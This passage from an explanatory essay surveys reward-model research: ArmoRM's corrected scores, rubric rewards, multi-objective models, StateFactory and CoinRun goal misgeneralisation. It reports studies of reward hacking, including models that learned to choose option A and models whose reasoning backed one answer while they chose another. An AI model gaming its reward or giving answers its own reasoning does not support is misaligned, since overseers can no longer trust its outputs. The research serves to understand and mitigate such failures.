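Most of the 19 scores rise with an answer's length. ArmoRM therefore subtracts from each score the multiple of the verbosity score that makes the result uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. This also removes credit for any real advantage of longer answers, and the correction may be wrong for prompts where length and quality are related differently than in that dataset.

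Finally, a small neural network reads the prompt and chooses the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Its developers trained it on comparisons. Here is a simplified example with two scores, in which the correction subtracts 0.4 times verbosity from helpfulness and leaves safety unchanged:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness before correction | 0.9 | 0.6 |
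| Verbosity | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness after correction | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Total with weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Total with weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The short answer scores higher if the prompt requires caution, and the long one scores higher if safety hardly matters. Lancaster's consumer keeps one utility function, but ArmoRM sets its weights separately for each prompt, so on an unfamiliar prompt it could score each characteristic correctly and still weight them badly.

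RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on it, and the single-score model it was built from scored 83.6. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions and reasoning, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. ArmoRM also learned from additional data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring characteristics separately.

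### Writing a new list for each prompt

Developers can also write the characteristics as a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own weighted criteria. A maths problem with one checkable answer is a special case with a single criterion of weight 1.

The reward also depends on how accurately each criterion is checked. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images. If a program can check a criterion, a language model first extracts the relevant part of the answer without seeing the correct answer, and the program then compares the extracted part with the correct answer. A language model judges the remaining criteria. Essential criteria take priority over additional ones, so minor merits cannot easily make up for a serious mistake.

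*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters whose training on expert-written criteria carried over to unfamiliar tests of AI agents. This is evidence that the trained models could handle new tasks. The rubrics did not have to, because each new prompt gets a new rubric. Its writer must already know what matters in the new situation, just as a manufacturer must decide which properties of a prototype to measure.

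### Do separate scores help with unfamiliar prompts?

Separate scores sometimes make a reward model worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, compared three designs: one score learned from comparisons, several scores learned from ratings, and a joint model that learns both kinds from a shared internal representation. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for versions based on Gemma 2B, a small language model:

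| | 400,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One score, trained alone | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Several scores, trained alone | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| One score from the joint model | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| Several scores from the joint model | 63.6% | 65.4% |

The several scores trained alone were about as accurate as guessing, which would be right about half the time. Zhang and colleagues blame a shortage of good ratings, which cost more to collect than comparisons. The joint model's single score gave the best results. Learning to predict the separate ratings had improved the representation used to compute that score, even though the score did not use the predictions themselves.

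They also tested the models on prompts from a different source than the training data. A language model wrote up to 405 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a larger "gold" reward model scored that choice. With GRM, an existing single-score method, the gold score fell as the number of candidates grew, because GRM had more chances to pick answers that scored well for the wrong reasons. Adding the output of a separate several-score model gave better results than GRM, but worse than an ordinary single-score model. The gold score of the joint model's choices kept rising. The gold model was itself an AI trained on human preferences, so the experiment measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

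A reward model can also find its own characteristics. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as a weighted sum of learned factors. Neither the factors nor their weights can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The table shows accuracy after training on 40,000 comparisons:

| Test | Gemma 2B, single score | Gemma 2B, factors | Gemma 2 2B, single score | Gemma 2 2B, factors |
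|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 68.8% | 74.2% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 75.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 79.7% |

The factors helped more on the three unfamiliar tests than on the familiar one, but the gains were smaller for the newer Gemma 2. For a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters, RewardBench accuracy rose only from 93.1 to 93.6 percent. The method also accounts for uncertainty about the factors, which may explain part of the improvement.

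One effect is close to what the designers of separate ratings wanted. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12, even though nobody had told the model that length was a problem.

### Unfamiliar tasks

The strongest evidence for describing a situation by its characteristics comes from agents in text-based environments. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models could judge an agent's progress towards a goal, such as putting a hot mug in a cabinet. The five environments covered household tasks, science experiments, text adventures, online shopping and stacking blocks. The measure of error was

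error = √[(1 − ρ) ÷ 2]

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true progress. The error is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation.

Reward models trained in one environment had an average error of 0.29 there and 0.60 in the other four, which is worse than the 0.54 from a simple baseline that assumes steady progress. A model trained on all five had an error of 0.28, so the higher error came from unfamiliar environments, not from the task itself.

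Shen and colleagues propose an alternative, StateFactory, that needs no training on these environments. A language model describes the current situation as a list of objects, each with properties such as location and temperature, and describes the goal in the same way. The reward is the similarity between the two descriptions. StateFactory's average error was 0.297, close to that of the model trained on everything.

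StateFactory uses a much larger language model than the trained reward models do, which may explain part of its advantage. A fairer comparison is with the same language model rating progress directly, which had an error of 0.322. StateFactory did better than direct rating in three environments but worse in text adventures and blocks.

Shen and colleagues also varied how finely StateFactory describes a situation:

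| Description of the situation | Error |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | 0.57 |
| Summary in ordinary text | 0.43 |
| Separate objects | 0.35 |
| Separate objects with separate properties | 0.30 |

If "blue mug on the table" is treated as a single item, the mug's colour interferes with measuring whether it has moved. Separating the properties solves this, and it also helped agents choose actions. When StateFactory ranked an agent's possible actions, the agent's success rate on household tasks rose from 34 to 56 percent.

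### Which characteristics do people's comparisons reveal?

Most reward models learn from comparisons that nobody has broken down into characteristics. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) recovered the characteristics from seven such datasets. They turned the difference between each pair of answers into numbers and trained a small network to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible characteristics. A language model then named each characteristic, for example "uses emojis", and a logit regression measured its effect on people's choices.

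These short descriptions achieved 67 percent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. As a check, Movva and colleagues compared them with the reasons some people had written for their choices. About 60 percent of the reasons matched at least one characteristic found for the same pair, compared with 33 percent for characteristics picked at random from those not found for it.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, for example, researchers cannot learn from people's choices whether they would prefer traditional ones. Similarly, economists could not learn the value of portability from sales of desktop computers. The range of answers depends on how researchers produce them. Researchers on two projects gave people the same instructions for starting conversations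 about values. In one project, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In the other, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

Even a characteristic that varies enough may not have a stable weight. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants. People also differ within a dataset. In one, most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues measured this variation with the same kind of random coefficients that economists use to model car buyers.

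A weight can also be misleading outside the data that produced it. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that people disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to their questions. A reward model could learn to penalise the subject itself, and would then score poor advice highly when someone asked about sustainability.

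Knowing the characteristics makes some of these problems easier to fix. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. A reward model trained on these votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9 percent of safety tests, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases, and the figure rose to 46.2 percent with no significant loss elsewhere. They had to decide for themselves that these votes were wrong, because the data only recorded what people had chosen.

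### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives the best-known example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

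The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as a larger screen always came with extra weight in the old laptops. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and it went to the gem 89 percent of the time.

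Later work confirmed the coin result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the randomly placed coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent, but did not seek the coin out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement when just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. Conjoint surveys similarly vary screen size and weight independently to separate their effects.

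The CoinRun researchers knew which correlation to break, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that does not require developers to know the wrong goal in advance. The method still assumes that developers can train the agent in situations where the intended and wrong goals differ, and that the reward is reliable in those situations. An unforeseen situation may meet neither condition.

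Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They trained others on the same problems with the options shuffled, and tested them all on shuffled problems:

| Model | Training | Correct answers | Chose option A |
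|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Shuffled | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Always A | 31% | 94% |

Larger Qwen models, including one slightly smaller than the Llama model, mostly kept solving the problems, so size alone does not explain which models fail. Lost maths ability does not fully explain the failures either. On 66 percent of all test problems, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters chose a wrong option after writing reasoning that, according to an AI judge, supported the correct answer. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the share at 19 percent. With shuffled training, the two figures were 6 percent and zero.

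The habit also spread to other subjects, such as biology and management. On 50 questions about these subjects, the smallest model in the table chose A 72 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 percent after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues then used shuffled problems to further train the models that had learned to choose A. Some recovered on maths, but in two of its three training runs the smallest model still chose A on about 84 percent of the other questions. Developers who break the link later may therefore correct the goal only in the kind of situation they use for the later training.

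### Unfamiliar inputs and a changed ontology

All these experiments used new inputs that could be described in existing terms. A reward model given an unfamiliar prompt still reads text and scores helpfulness. The CoinRun agent saw the same coins and walls in different places. If the ontology changed, the agent's old definition of a coin might no longer apply.

No published study seems to have tested whether an AI system's learned values survive such a change. *OPINE-World* (2026) comes close. Its agent plays unfamiliar games in which a later level may introduce new kinds of objects, relations or actions, and it explores to find out where its current ontology fails. But nobody tells the agent its goal or how the game awards points, so it has to discover these as it plays. The experiment tests how an agent can improve its ontology, but not whether it can keep an old goal while doing so.

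Developers could study a modest version of the problem with a system like ArmoRM. Its 19 scores are weighted sums of one language model's internal numbers, and the same weights wouldn't give meaningful scores in a language model that represents text differently. Developers would normally fit new weights to the old ratings, which works because both models can process the rated answers. The ratings then serve the same purpose as the specification in Hibbard's proposal.

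A harder test would use ratings from a period when two properties always occurred together, and a new model that can distinguish them. As in the BART study, researchers would make their forecast first, recording the system's scores for cases where the properties differ before asking people to judge those cases.
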